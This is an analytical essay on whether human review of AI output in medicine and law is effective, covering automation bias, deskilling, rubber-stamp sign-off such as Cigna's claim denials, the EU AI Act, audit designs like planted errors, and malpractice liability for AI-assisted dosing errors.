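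The course clearly did not make the physicians immune to flawed advice, but without an untrained group the trial cannot show whether it helped. The trial also had no group working without AI, so it cannot show whether flawed advice was worse than none. The advice contained errors in half the cases, which is probably far more often than a doctor would see with a current model.

Experience only partly protects experts from being misled by wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms. The radiologists believed that a new AI product was suggesting the grades, but the researchers had chosen them. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When a suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3%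 to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The task was reading images, but a doctor who has had a long run of good answers from a language model may also be inclined to accept a wrong one.

It probably also matters whether experts form their own view before they see the model's answer. CORA's users had to commit to an answer first, but doctors in a clinic don't have to. Nine of the German trainees described using a model to check a view they had already formed. But seven thought that general practitioners were especially likely to accept an answer uncritically because they often work alone, and three recalled being at risk of being strongly influenced themselves. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested suggestions that arrived while physicians were still questioning the patient, and it also found a sign of overreliance. Writing down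 a diagnosis before asking the model is an easy way to keep the two opinions independent.

Evidence from real consultations is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared doctors' notes from consultations with and without help from a chatbot called PreA. Software did little better than chance at sorting the notes into the two groups, and the diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly. If doctors had been copying the chatbot's assessments wholesale, some difference would probably have appeared. But if the chatbot's conclusions usually matched those the doctor would have reached alone, the notes would look alike whether or not the doctor had thought the case through.

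### Do professionals lose the skill?

Automation bias affects decisions people make after seeing the software's answer. Deskilling is the slower loss of an ability through lack of practice. People may notice it only when the software is unavailable or when they have to judge whether it is wrong.

The usual evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which software can mark possible growths on the live picture of the bowel. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) mentions that researchers have documented a loss of skill among doctors exposed to such software. Spotting a growth on a screen is a different ability from weighing a patient's history, so doctors who discuss cases with a language model may lose more skill or less. Comparing doctors' results before and after a hospital adopts software can also mislead, because the patients or the workload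 may have changed at the same time.

The evidence is thinner for language models. According to *Large language models in emergency medicine education*, warnings about accepting a model's answers too soon come from opinion articles and surveys. The paper also cites experimental work in which structured help from a model improved immediate performance, but with a risk that learners would propose fewer diagnoses of their own. The German trainees named deskilling as a danger, but Dreher and colleagues interviewed them and did not test their skills. A direct test would have some trainees work with a model for a year and others without one, then examine both groups without it.

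Seeing the model's answer first is probably riskier for trainee doctors than for experienced ones, who learned to reason before these models existed. A trainee who always asks the model first may never learn enough to recognise a wrong answer. Junior lawyers face a similar problem because they have long trained partly by doing legal research and writing first drafts, and firms now give these tasks to models. Trainees can also learn from a model when it suggests a diagnosis or an argument they had missed, which is more likely to help if they have already attempted the problem.

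Losing a skill does little harm if nobody needs it any more, as with counting blood cells by hand. How much harm it does when doctors lose diagnostic skill therefore depends on whether language models are becoming so much better at diagnosis that doctors can add little.

### The hardest case for keeping a doctor in charge

Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, is the most difficult example for the view that doctors should have the last word. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) accompanied a paper in *Science* on October 22. The system works through a simulated case by asking for information, ordering tests and revising its diagnosis as the results arrive. On 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, it found the expected diagnosis 83% of the time, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026).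 Generalist physicians managed 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

These figures make doctors look worse than they are in practice. Each physician worked alone, but a generalist would normally consult a specialist on such a hard case. The cases were simulations with a known answer, and nobody measured whether patients got better. The gap was smaller in the emergency study that Michigan Public covered. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model was right or nearly right in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for physicians. Microsoft plans a hospital study in Boston that will compare its system's assessments of real patients with those of physicians. Still, these limitations would have to account for a gap of 47 points on the hard cases and 33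 on the ordinary ones.

In an August *JAMA* essay described by Medical Economics, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argued that once AI alone is consistently better than doctors alone, a doctor who steps in to correct it is likely to make care worse. They relied partly on a 2024 analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. It found that combining people and AI improved results where people did better than the AI, but made them worse than the AI's own where the AI did better. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies similarly found that doctors working with AI did not outperform the AI alone.

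Two of the essay's four authors have a financial interest in medical AI. Neal Khosla runs a company in the field, and Vinod Khosla has invested in that company and in OpenAI. The essay acknowledges that most of its evidence comes from simulations. One exception is a 2023 trial in which patients with diabetes adjusted their insulin with help from a voice-based AI. They reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, while patients under ordinary care by doctors took more than 56. Adjusting one drug towards a measurable target is a much narrower task than diagnosing an unknown illness.

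Doctors often fail to benefit from having a good answer. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned physicians to diagnose written cases with or without a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the 50 participants' median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that chance could explain. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

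Some of the physicians may not have known how to question the model well. Another explanation is algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject a machine's advice even after learning that the machine is more accurate. Emanuel and his co-authors say that about three quarters of studies on the subject have found this aversion, and that it is strongest among highly trained experts.

### When does an override help?

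Many rules on medical AI assume that a human reviewer makes it safer. AHRQ, the US government agency for research on healthcare quality, warns that people are not always effective or consistent reviewers. Even a conscientious reviewer can do harm, because overriding the model improves results only if the reviewer is right more often than the model on the overridden cases. Average accuracy over all cases doesn't show whether this is true, since a good reviewer might step in only where the model is weak.

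Suppose a model makes 100 diagnoses and gets 83 right, as in Microsoft's hard cases. A doctor reviewing them rejects half of the 17 wrong ones and replaces 36% of those with the correct diagnosis, which corrects about three cases (17 × 0.5 × 0.36 ≈ 3.1). Each correct diagnosis the doctor rejects becomes an error, so the review leaves fewer correct diagnoses than the model alone if the doctor rejects more than three of the 83 correct ones, or about 4%.

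The example uses the physicians' average of 36% for the cases the model gets wrong. Physicians might do worse than that on these cases, because some are hard for everybody, or better if they have relevant information that the model lacks.

In the CORA experiment, the physicians were right at first in 521 decisions, and CORA was wrong in 48 of those. CORA was also right in 171 decisions that the physicians had first got wrong, so it was right in 644 overall (521 − 48 + 171), or 87.5%. If the physicians had copied CORA every time instead of using their judgement to override it, they would have scored about five points higher.

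In 219 decisions, either the physician or CORA was right at first, but not both. The physicians declined CORA's answer in 92 of these, rightly in 31 and wrongly in 61. Even when they thought no citation supported CORA, 33 of their 56 refusals were mistakes. They abandoned a right answer for CORA's wrong one in 17 of the 219 decisions, so in Chanda and colleagues' data, too little reliance did more harm than too much.

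This is a real argument for deference, but only in a narrow situation. CORA had the same written information as the physicians, and the researchers used only questions for which its search had found enough evidence. The physicians also had something to contribute, since they would have been right in 692 decisions, or 94%, if they had known when to trust CORA and when to trust themselves. Better diagnostic skill alone might not bring them closer to that figure, because they would also need to recognise when CORA was likely to be wrong, and the citations had misled them about that.

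### What can a less accurate checker add?

A reviewer who reasons less well than the model may still have information that the model lacks. The *JAMA* essay compares medicine with chess, in which computers alone had overtaken even the best human-computer teams by 2017. But a chess program has complete information about the position, while a medical model has only what somebody has typed, recorded or measured. Michigan Public notes that the model in the emergency study received only text, whereas clinicians also respond to images, sounds and nonverbal cues. For example, a patient may say the pain is mild but wince when the doctor touches the abdomen.

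A doctor who notices a patient wince can add that observation and ask the model again instead of overriding it. This uses the new fact without requiring the doctor to reason from it better than the model does. The doctor still has to examine the patient and know which facts are worth adding, which is a skill that could fade. A lawyer does the same kind of work when asking a dismissed warehouse worker about earlier written warnings.

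Even a perfect diagnosis leaves open what to do about it. Whether a frail patient should have an operation depends partly on what they are willing to risk for a longer life. The warehouse worker might prefer a quick settlement and a good reference to a lawsuit that is likely to succeed. A model can ask about such preferences and may explain the options well. The patient or client still has to choose, and a professional can make sure they understand the choice and make it themselves.

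Reviewers can easily catch some gross errors even if they can't reason as well as the model. A pharmacist who sees a penicillin allergy in the record can stop a prescription for penicillin without knowing how to diagnose the infection. A paralegal who looks up a case and finds a different one at that volume and page has found an error, even if the model would write a better brief. The override test is easy to pass in these cases because the reviewer relies on a source that is nearly always right on that point. The evidence that people make AI worse mostly concerns cases where a person's judgement competes with the model's over the same facts, rather than this kind of verification.

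Someone still has to carry out these checks, and a busy clinic allows less time for them than an experiment does. When doctors cannot tell whether the model is wrong, following its diagnosis may give the patient the best chance, while overriding it may harm the patient and perhaps one day count as negligence. But if they follow it, signing the diagnosis as their own is misleading. They can honestly vouch only for the examination they carried out, the records they checked and their reasons for trusting the model on a case of this kind.

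## Where does human review become a formality?

A professional who signs off on a draft needs enough time, the right information and the skill to recognise a mistake. The review is nominal if the professional lacks any of these. Outsiders can rarely detect nominal review, just as they can rarely tell when a lawyer has signed a brief without reading it.

Software can now draft doctors' replies to the messages that many American patients send through online portals. In a simulation published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025, Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages, each with an AI-generated draft reply. Four of the drafts contained a false statement or an omission that could harm the patient. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that the doctors missed two thirds of the faulty drafts on average, and only one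 doctor addressed all four. Afterwards, 90% of the doctors agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

An edit to an AI draft is weak evidence that anyone checked the facts. In the simulation described in epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025), 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors failed to fix each error, but they sent only 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. Many of the doctors who missed an error must therefore have edited the draft without correcting it. The simulation had no group of doctors writing their own replies, so it cannot show whether patients would have received better answers without the software.

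### How often do drafts go out unchanged?

In real clinics, the share of drafts that nobody edits varies widely. Taylor and colleagues found that doctors in the pilot at the University of California, Davis, left 14.9% of 960 notes unedited and changed a median of 9% of the words. One doctor changed an average of 1.9% of the words, and another changed 69.3%. Specialty explains part of that range, but personal habits probably matter too.

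In *Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes*, Sanmark, Vartiainen and colleagues (2026) studied a scribe at Capio, a large health care provider in Sweden. Of 376,596 AI-generated notes, 138,196 (37%) had no recorded edits, although the paper also puts the share at about 42%. Clinicians had accepted some of these notes unchanged, edited others later in the medical record system, and discarded others, but the researchers could not tell how many fell into each group. Some of the researchers work for the company that makes the scribe.

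The highest figure for accepted text also comes from a vendor. *KnowBench* (Kang and Zhang, 2026) reports that clinicians kept 97.99% of the text drafted by the vendor's software, across more than a million signed notes. It counts every word kept as work saved. The paper acknowledges that clinicians sign notes containing errors, and that high acceptance with almost no review time would be a sign of rubber-stamping, but it does not publish the review times. Some of the accepted text may be standard wording or material carried over from the previous visit. The software also uses earlier signed notes to write the next draft, so an error that a doctor misses before signing can reappear in later drafts.

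Other evidence suggests that clinicians use drafts more carefully. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that in real-world pilots, clinicians seldom used drafted replies and nearly always needed to edit them. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* found that clinicians in a Dutch hospital used the draft for 58% of replies. Those who used more than a tenth of a draft kept about 86% of it.

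An unedited draft may also have needed no changes. The Davis doctors had no concerns about 68% of the drafts they rated, so they could have left far more than 14.9% of their notes unedited without missing anything. To find out whether doctors are checking, researchers have to know which drafts contained errors, as Biro and colleagues did.

People whose task is to find faults in AI can also stop looking closely. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people tested generative AI for problems and could have software draft their reports. They submitted 150 of 160 reports without edits. One participant said that when working with the AI, they "didn't spend much time actually thinking about it".

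Thorough checking can use up the time the software was supposed to save. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians reviewed drafts for 24 cases and judged them about as good as their own reports, but saved no significant time because they still had to verify everything. The Dutch clinicians wrote faster when they started from a draft, but reading it took up the time they had saved. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a study in which errors and unnecessary details in drafts gave doctors more editing to do. The Swedish clinicians who answered a survey, however, reported that their time per note fell from 6.69 minutes to 4.72. They may have saved time because the drafts were good or because they checked them less.

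### Cigna's 1.2 seconds per claim

An employer that wants to save money can pressure reviewers by measuring their speed. The American health insurer Cigna did this before language models were in common use. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PXDX, Cigna's system for denying claims. Many states require an insurer's doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Cigna's software compared each patient's diagnosis with a list of the tests and treatments the company accepted for it, and flagged mismatches. Doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files.

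Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in two months. If that doctor had done nothing else for 42 eight-hour days, there would have been ten seconds for each claim. Every month, Cigna sent its medical directors a scorecard showing how many cases they had cleared.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said the system was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that patients had already received care before their claims were reviewed.

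One of the denials was for a $350 vitamin D blood test, which Cigna called medically unnecessary even though the test had confirmed that the patient had a deficiency. He appealed, and seven months after the test an outside doctor ruled in his favour. Cigna estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal a PXDX denial, so most wrong denials would have gone undetected. The doctors who signed the denials were qualified to judge the claims, but they didn't have the time or the patients' files to do so.

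### What can the reviewer see?

When a language model summarises a file, the person relying on the summary may not see the file itself. For example, a doctor who takes over a patient with years of records may now start from an AI summary. The doctor can check it only by reading the records, which is the work the summary was supposed to replace.

Omissions are hard to find even with the full record at hand. *CARE* (2026) describes a small study in which three clinicians compared AI summaries with the source text and marked important sentences that the summaries had left out. Without software to point out likely gaps, they found 47% of the omissions. All three had co-written the paper, and they presumably tried harder than a tired doctor at the start of a shift would. As *For the record* explains, catching an omission means recognising what is absent. A doctor who has only the summary, or a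 lawyer who has only a model's digest of a thousand pages of evidence, has nothing to compare it with.

People also fail to check AI output when they don't realise AI produced it, as reportedly happened when the English prosecutor took a non-existent case from an internet search.

The skill needed to review work may disappear slowly. If today's associates mostly approve drafts written by language models, in ten years they will supervise work they have hardly done themselves, and their firms may not notice the loss of skill until the current partners retire.

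### How can a better model leave more errors?

The errors that remain after review depend on how many the model makes and how many the reviewers miss:

errors that survive = model's error rate × share of errors that reviewers miss

| Model's error rate | Share reviewers catch | Errors that survive |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | 2.0% |
| 4% | 90% | 0.4% |
| 4% | 50% | 2.0% |
| 4% | 40% | 2.4% |

A more accurate model can let more mistakes reach patients if doctors review its output less carefully. For example, a hospital might replace a model that has a 20% error rate with one that has a 4% error rate. If its doctors caught 90% of the old model's errors but catch only 40% of the new model's, the share of outputs that reach patients with an error rises slightly, from 2% to 2.4%. The doctors would have to catch half of the new model's errors to keep that share at 2%.

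Doctors may well catch a smaller share of errors as models improve. They find something wrong in one in five of the weaker model's drafts, but only one in 25 of the better model's drafts is faulty, which makes it tempting to skim. The remaining errors are also likely to be harder to spot, since an improved model probably stops making the obvious ones first. If so, the share caught would fall even if the doctors tried just as hard.

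The figures in the table are illustrative, but the share of errors that reviewers miss also makes a large difference to estimates from real data. As estimated earlier, about 49 signed notes from the Davis pilot would still contain a potentially serious error if review worked as well as it did for speech-recognition notes. If doctors instead missed two thirds of such errors in the drafts, as in the patient-message simulation, the number would be about 270. The true figure is probably lower than 270, because the Davis doctors had just seen the patients they were writing about.

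The formula also implies that review matters less once a model is accurate enough. Without review, a model with a 0.5% error rate would leave fewer mistakes than most of the combinations in the table.

### Who takes the blame when review fails?

When an error gets past a nominal review, the person who signed is the easiest to blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares that person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the person closest to an automated system takes the blame for a failure they could barely control, which protects the system's reputation.

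Elish's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water in a key tank, so the operators inferred the level from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. News reports blamed human error. She accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but points out that designers had given them misleading information and that managers had ignored recurring faults for weeks.

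Most of the sanctioned lawyers do not fit this description, because they could have looked up the cases and had weeks or months to correct the record. A clinic doctor with 30 AI-drafted notes to sign at the end of the day fits it better. The employer chose the software and set the schedule, but the medical board can discipline only the doctor. Judge Robinson seems to have recognised a similar problem in the Kansas patent case, where she did not fine the lawyer whose superiors had told him not to review the substance of the brief.

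*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 of these policies. They govern algorithms such as the risk scores that help judges decide whether to release a defendant before trial. The policies rely on people to catch an algorithm's mistakes, but Green argues that the vast majority of research suggests people cannot do so reliably. He also argues that requiring human oversight does further damage by making faulty algorithms look safe and letting agencies and vendors shift responsibility to front-line staff.

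Green would still let people oversee algorithms, but an agency would first have to justify in writing why it should use the algorithm and show evidence that the planned oversight works. That justification would need public review and approval before the agency could use the algorithm. Green was writing about government before language models were common, but a hospital could follow the first part of the proposal by measuring how many errors its doctors catch before it relies on their review.

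Defenders of human oversight can reply that a named person gives victims somebody to hold to account. In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) list identifiable actors, ways to question them and the possibility of consequences among the conditions for accountability. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes how food ration shops in India relied on Aadhaar, the national biometric identity system, and no identifiable person was effectively responsible when the system denied somebody food.

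A lawsuit against Cigna supports this reply. The company's health plans required a medical director to decide whether care was necessary, and Cigna argued that it complied because its doctors used the algorithm. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reports that Judge Dale Drozd rejected this argument. He wrote that the plans did not let an algorithm make the decision even if "a medical director pushes the button". He dismissed some of the claims and has not yet decided whether the rest are true. According to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), which the parties filed in August, the trial date is November 30, 2027.

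The patients can make this argument only because a human decision was required. But they are suing the company that designed the process, not the doctors who clicked. A rule requiring human review therefore seems to work best when the institution is held accountable for whether the review was real. That also answers much of Green's objection, since the institution can no longer avoid blame by pointing to the person who signed.

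### What does the EU's AI Act require?

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is meant to prevent nominal review of systems the Act classes as high-risk. As *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) summarises it, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system. Under Article 26, organisations that use a high-risk system must assign its oversight to trained, competent staff with enough authority to carry it out.

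This is stricter than requiring a human to take part. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) contrasts it with the EU's data protection law, which restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing". An employer might try to satisfy that wording by having somebody click on every decision, but someone who clicks every 1.2 seconds is not overseeing the process effectively.

Even so, a reviewer who can override a system may not notice when they should. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) cites a warning by the legal scholar Fink that the overseer may become a "liability sponge" for failures they could not realistically have prevented. This resembles Elish's worry, and it applies most where a company trains its reviewers in name only and gives them too little time.

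The Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act lists, including the administration of justice, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as some medical devices. Much of the software that drafts briefs and clinical notes will probably never be covered. The listed uses in justice concern tools for courts rather than for lawyers. The Swedish scribe is in the lowest class of medical device, which manufacturers can usually certify themselves, while the Act's high-risk category covers products that need an outside assessment.

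### What would make the review real?

One design separates the doctor's review from the AI's conversation with the patient. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, tested it with a Google system that interviews patients by text. A second part of the software checks each reply and tries to remove individual medical advice. After the interview, the system writes a note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A doctor reads these alongside the full transcript, edits them, and either approves the message or arranges a follow-up. The doctor can check the note against the transcript without a patient waiting for an immediate answer.

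Across 60 scenarios with actors as patients, the review took about 40% less of a doctor's time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. But the reviewing doctors' edits improved the diagnosis in only 6.7% of scenarios and made it worse in 21.7%. Independent physicians judged the final decision appropriate in only half of the scenarios, though that was more than when human clinicians did the interviews under the same restrictions. The reviewers had a median of 12 years' experience, which future reviewers may not have if software takes over the interviews.

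In this design the doctor still sees the AI's diagnosis before forming a view. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends asking for the reviewer's own judgement first. It also recommends auditing a sample of the agreements and requiring a written reason for agreeing as well as for disagreeing, since agreement is otherwise the quicker choice.

A minimum review time is simpler to introduce. Clinicians cannot transfer a note from the Swedish scribe to the medical record until a mandatory review period has passed, and managers can monitor how often clinicians edit the notes. Doctors may still not read the note, since they can answer emails while the timer runs. But a minimum would make a quota like Cigna's take far more of doctors' time. At one minute per claim, 300,000 denials would have taken at least 5,000 hours instead of 100.

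Audit trails help people work out what happened when something goes wrong. Ojewale and colleagues propose a time-stamped log that nobody can alter without leaving a trace. They describe an imaginary health system where patients' follow-up care is delayed after doctors start using AI to draft notes. Its safety team would need to know which version of the model was running, who approved it, and how often doctors accepted its suggestions with few changes. If the log also recorded how long each draft was open, the team could spot the combination of high acceptance and minimal review time that Kang and Zhang describe, but they still could not tell whether the doctor was paying attention.

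Planted errors measure more directly whether reviewers catch mistakes. Airport security already does this by inserting images of weapons into X-ray pictures of passengers' bags. A hospital could insert a known mistake into an occasional draft, see whether the doctor corrects it, and remove it automatically before the note enters the record. Doctors who expect such tests also have a reason to keep reading when the model is usually right. Twenty planted errors would be too few to measure one doctor's catch rate precisely, because someone who caught ten could have a true rate anywhere from about 28% to 72%. Pooling results across a department would make them more useful, and doctors would probably accept the tests more readily if the hospital did not use the results for discipline.

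No hospital can do all of this for every document. Devanand, Verghese and colleagues (2026), in *A pragmatic risk-stratified framework for using large language models*, suggest matching the amount of oversight in intensive care to how much harm an error could do and whether it could be undone. They put drafting a discharge summary in the lowest tier and setting a drug dose in the highest, which they would restrict to research and controlled pilots. They have not tested the framework, and they seem too optimistic in putting discharge summaries in the lowest tier. That choice assumes that people will readily notice errors in the summaries, but a wrong dose in a summary can pass to the patient's next doctor. A hospital could test the assumption by planting errors in its own discharge summaries.

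## Who pays when a client or patient is harmed?

An 82-year-old patient with an irregular heartbeat needs apixaban, a blood thinner, to prevent a stroke. The usual dose is 5 mg twice a day. The US label recommends half that for anyone who meets at least two of three criteria: being 80 or older, weighing 60 kg or less, and having a creatinine level of at least 1.5 mg/dL, which can indicate poor kidney function. This patient meets all three. The hospital's language model extracts the age, weight and creatinine correctly but recommends the full 5 mg, citing guideline wording that does not exist. A busy doctor approves the dose, and the patient bleeds so badly that they need intensive care.

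Xu constructed this example from patterns of error in the medical literature (*From “assistant” to “autonomous”*, 2026). The patient could sue the doctor, the hospital and the model's developer, and would have to prove something different against each.

### Suing the doctor

The patient can easily show that the doctor fell below the standard of care, because an expert witness can read the three criteria from the label. The doctor can answer that the model cited a guideline, but checking the label would have taken only a minute or two. Xu accepts that the doctor is the main person liable under current law, but he considers this incomplete because the invented reasoning was so convincing.

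The doctor's best defence is probably that the error may not have caused the bleed, since apixaban can cause bleeding even at the right dose. Suppose, for illustration, that 3 in 100 patients like this one would bleed severely within a year on the lower dose, and 5 in 100 on the higher. Three of every five bleeds on the higher dose would have happened anyway, so the chance that the error caused this one is 40% ((5 − 3)/5). A patient who must show that the error more likely than not caused the bleed would lose without other evidence, such as an unusually high level of the drug in the blood. To win on statistics alone, the patient would have to show that the wrong dose more than doubled the risk. Some American states would award part of the damages for a lost chance of a better outcome.

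### Suing the hospital

If the doctor is an employee, the hospital normally has to pay for the doctor's negligence even if it did nothing wrong itself. Many American doctors are independent contractors, and in those cases the hospital will argue that it isn't liable because it doesn't employ the doctor.

The patient can also accuse the hospital itself of negligence, for example because it never tested the model on patients with weak kidneys or gave doctors too little time to check its advice. An expert would then have to describe what a reasonable hospital does before adopting such a tool, and there is little settled practice to draw on. The hospital's best defence is that it required a doctor to approve every dose, but this weakens if the system's logs show that doctors approved nearly everything within seconds.

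A hospital that adapts a model takes on more risk. Xu notes that if the hospital writes its own instructions for the model or chooses the documents the model searches, a court may hold the hospital, rather than the developer, responsible for the result.

### Suing the developer

In the United States, manufacturers are usually liable for harm caused by their defective products, even if they took care. Under this rule, known as strict liability, the patient would have to prove that the model was defective and that the defect caused the bleed. But many states have not clearly decided whether software is a product. If it is not, the patient has to prove that the developer was careless, and the developer holds most of the evidence, such as test results and training records.

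The developer can also argue that the doctor is responsible. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, which American courts developed for prescription drugs, a manufacturer must warn the doctor, but not the patient, about a product's risks, because the doctor is supposed to weigh those risks for each patient. Xu argues that the doctrine does not fit language models, since a developer is better placed than a busy doctor to detect a fluent fabrication. This argument is good when the doctor is working outside their specialty, but less convincing when the error is in a dose that depends on three published numbers the doctor could look up.

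The developer's contracts with its users strengthen its position. They usually require users to check the output and make medical decisions themselves. The patient never agreed to these terms, so they don't normally waive the patient's claim, but the developer can cite them as evidence that the decision was the doctor's.

A similar argument succeeded in Alabama in *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation* (2023), a state Supreme Court case about a man who died after a heart screening at a clinic. HeartWise's software labelled each result normal or abnormal. A HeartWise witness testified that no independent doctor reviewed the report before the clinic received it, because the company did not practise medicine (quoted in the opinion on FindLaw). According to *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026), the developer escaped liability because its licence left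 final decisions to doctors. The software was much simpler than a language model, but developers of language models use the same kind of clause.

Some contracts go further and require the hospital to indemnify the developer, which means reimbursing it for any damages. Suppose a jury awards the patient $1 million and assigns 60% of the fault to the doctor, 10% to the hospital and 30% to the developer. With an enforceable indemnity clause, the hospital pays $400,000 and the developer nothing. The jury may never hear about the clause. Medical Economics (2025) notes that such terms can shift liability long before a case reaches court.

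Experts differ on who is held responsible. Martin Hilbert, who studies algorithms at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are holding companies responsible for what their AI systems do. The law professor Sara Gerke told Medical Economics that physicians and hospitals bear the burden under current law. Gerke's account fits the apixaban case better, because a doctor signed the order. Hilbert's may fit cases in which software harmed someone without a professional being involved.

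*Accountability for large language models in health care* (Mourão and Juliasse, 2026) describes a case with no obvious defendant. A patient follows a triage chatbot's advice and is diagnosed too late. No clinician wrote the advice, the hospital had approved the chatbot only for a less risky purpose, and the vendor disclaims clinical liability. The clinicians, the hospital and the vendor each have a plausible defence, so the patient may receive no compensation.

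### Does it matter that the model recommended the dose?

In *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019) worked out how the law would treat a doctor who follows or rejects AI advice. Their eight scenarios vary by whether the AI's advice matches standard care, whether it is right for the patient, and whether the doctor follows it.

| AI recommends | The advice is | If the doctor follows it | If the doctor rejects it |
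|---|---|---|---|
| Standard care | Right | No injury | Injury, and the doctor is liable |
| Standard care | Wrong | Injury, but no liability | No injury |
| Nonstandard care | Right | No injury | Injury, but no liability |
| Nonstandard care | Wrong | Injury, and the doctor is liable | No injury |

The doctor is liable only when nonstandard care causes an injury, regardless of what the AI recommended. The apixaban case belongs in the bottom row because 5 mg was the wrong dose for this patient under the label. The doctor could easily have missed this, since 5 mg is standard for most other patients.

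Price and colleagues concluded that doctors are legally safest if they use AI as a "confirmatory tool" for decisions they would have made anyway, according to AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*. The drawback, in their view, is that the law protects a doctor who rejects an AI's unusual but correct advice, even though the patient would have done better with the treatment it recommended.

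### What do mock jurors think?

Juries may not follow this scheme. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer tested it with another dosing case in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021). They recruited a representative sample of about 2,000 American adults in March 2020 and analysed 1,356 responses, having excluded the others mostly for failing comprehension checks. Each participant read about a cancer patient whose doctor consulted an approved AI system, which recommended either the standard chemotherapy dose of 900 mg or a nonstandard 4,500 mg. The doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and in every version the patient was harmed. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision.

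Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 (*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, 2026). They included German physicians because German courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint, while American juries choose between experts hired by each side. The table gives the average ratings, and higher ratings suggest a lower risk of liability.

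| The doctor | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German physicians, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts advice to give the standard dose | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 |
| Rejects advice to give the standard dose | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 |
| Accepts advice to give the nonstandard dose | 5.09 | 5.16 | 6.07 |
| Rejects advice to give the nonstandard dose | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 |

Under Price and colleagues' scheme, a doctor who accepts harmful nonstandard advice should be worse off than one who rejects such advice and gives the standard dose. The American participants in 2020 slightly preferred the doctor who accepted the advice, and in the later samples the two were statistically equivalent. Participants seem to have credited doctors both for giving standard care and for following the AI.

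Tacconelli and colleagues stress that the pattern persisted, but it became much weaker among Americans. The penalty for rejecting standard advice fell from 1.90 points to 0.71. Changing attitudes to AI could explain the drop, as could differences in wording or samples.

A jury would probably judge the doctor who prescribed apixaban more harshly than these ratings indicate. The experiments presented the nonstandard dose as personalised advice from an approved system, and no expert challenged it. The patient's lawyer would show the jury that the drug's label contradicted the dose and that the guideline cited for it did not exist.

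Researchers at Brown University and elsewhere tested the opposite situation, in which a doctor disagrees with AI that turns out to be right. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), more than 1,300 participants judged a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a chest abnormality. In the brain case, just over 56% sided with the patient when AI wasn't mentioned, and 50% did when the AI had also missed the bleed. The share rose to 72.9% when the AI had found the bleed, according to *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026). It was 78.7% when the AI had found the lung cancer that the radiologist missed.

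When both the AI and the radiologist had missed the brain bleed, half of the participants sided with the patient. That share fell to a third when participants were told how often the AI's negative results were wrong. Similar evidence might help the apixaban doctor if the model's dosing errors were rare.

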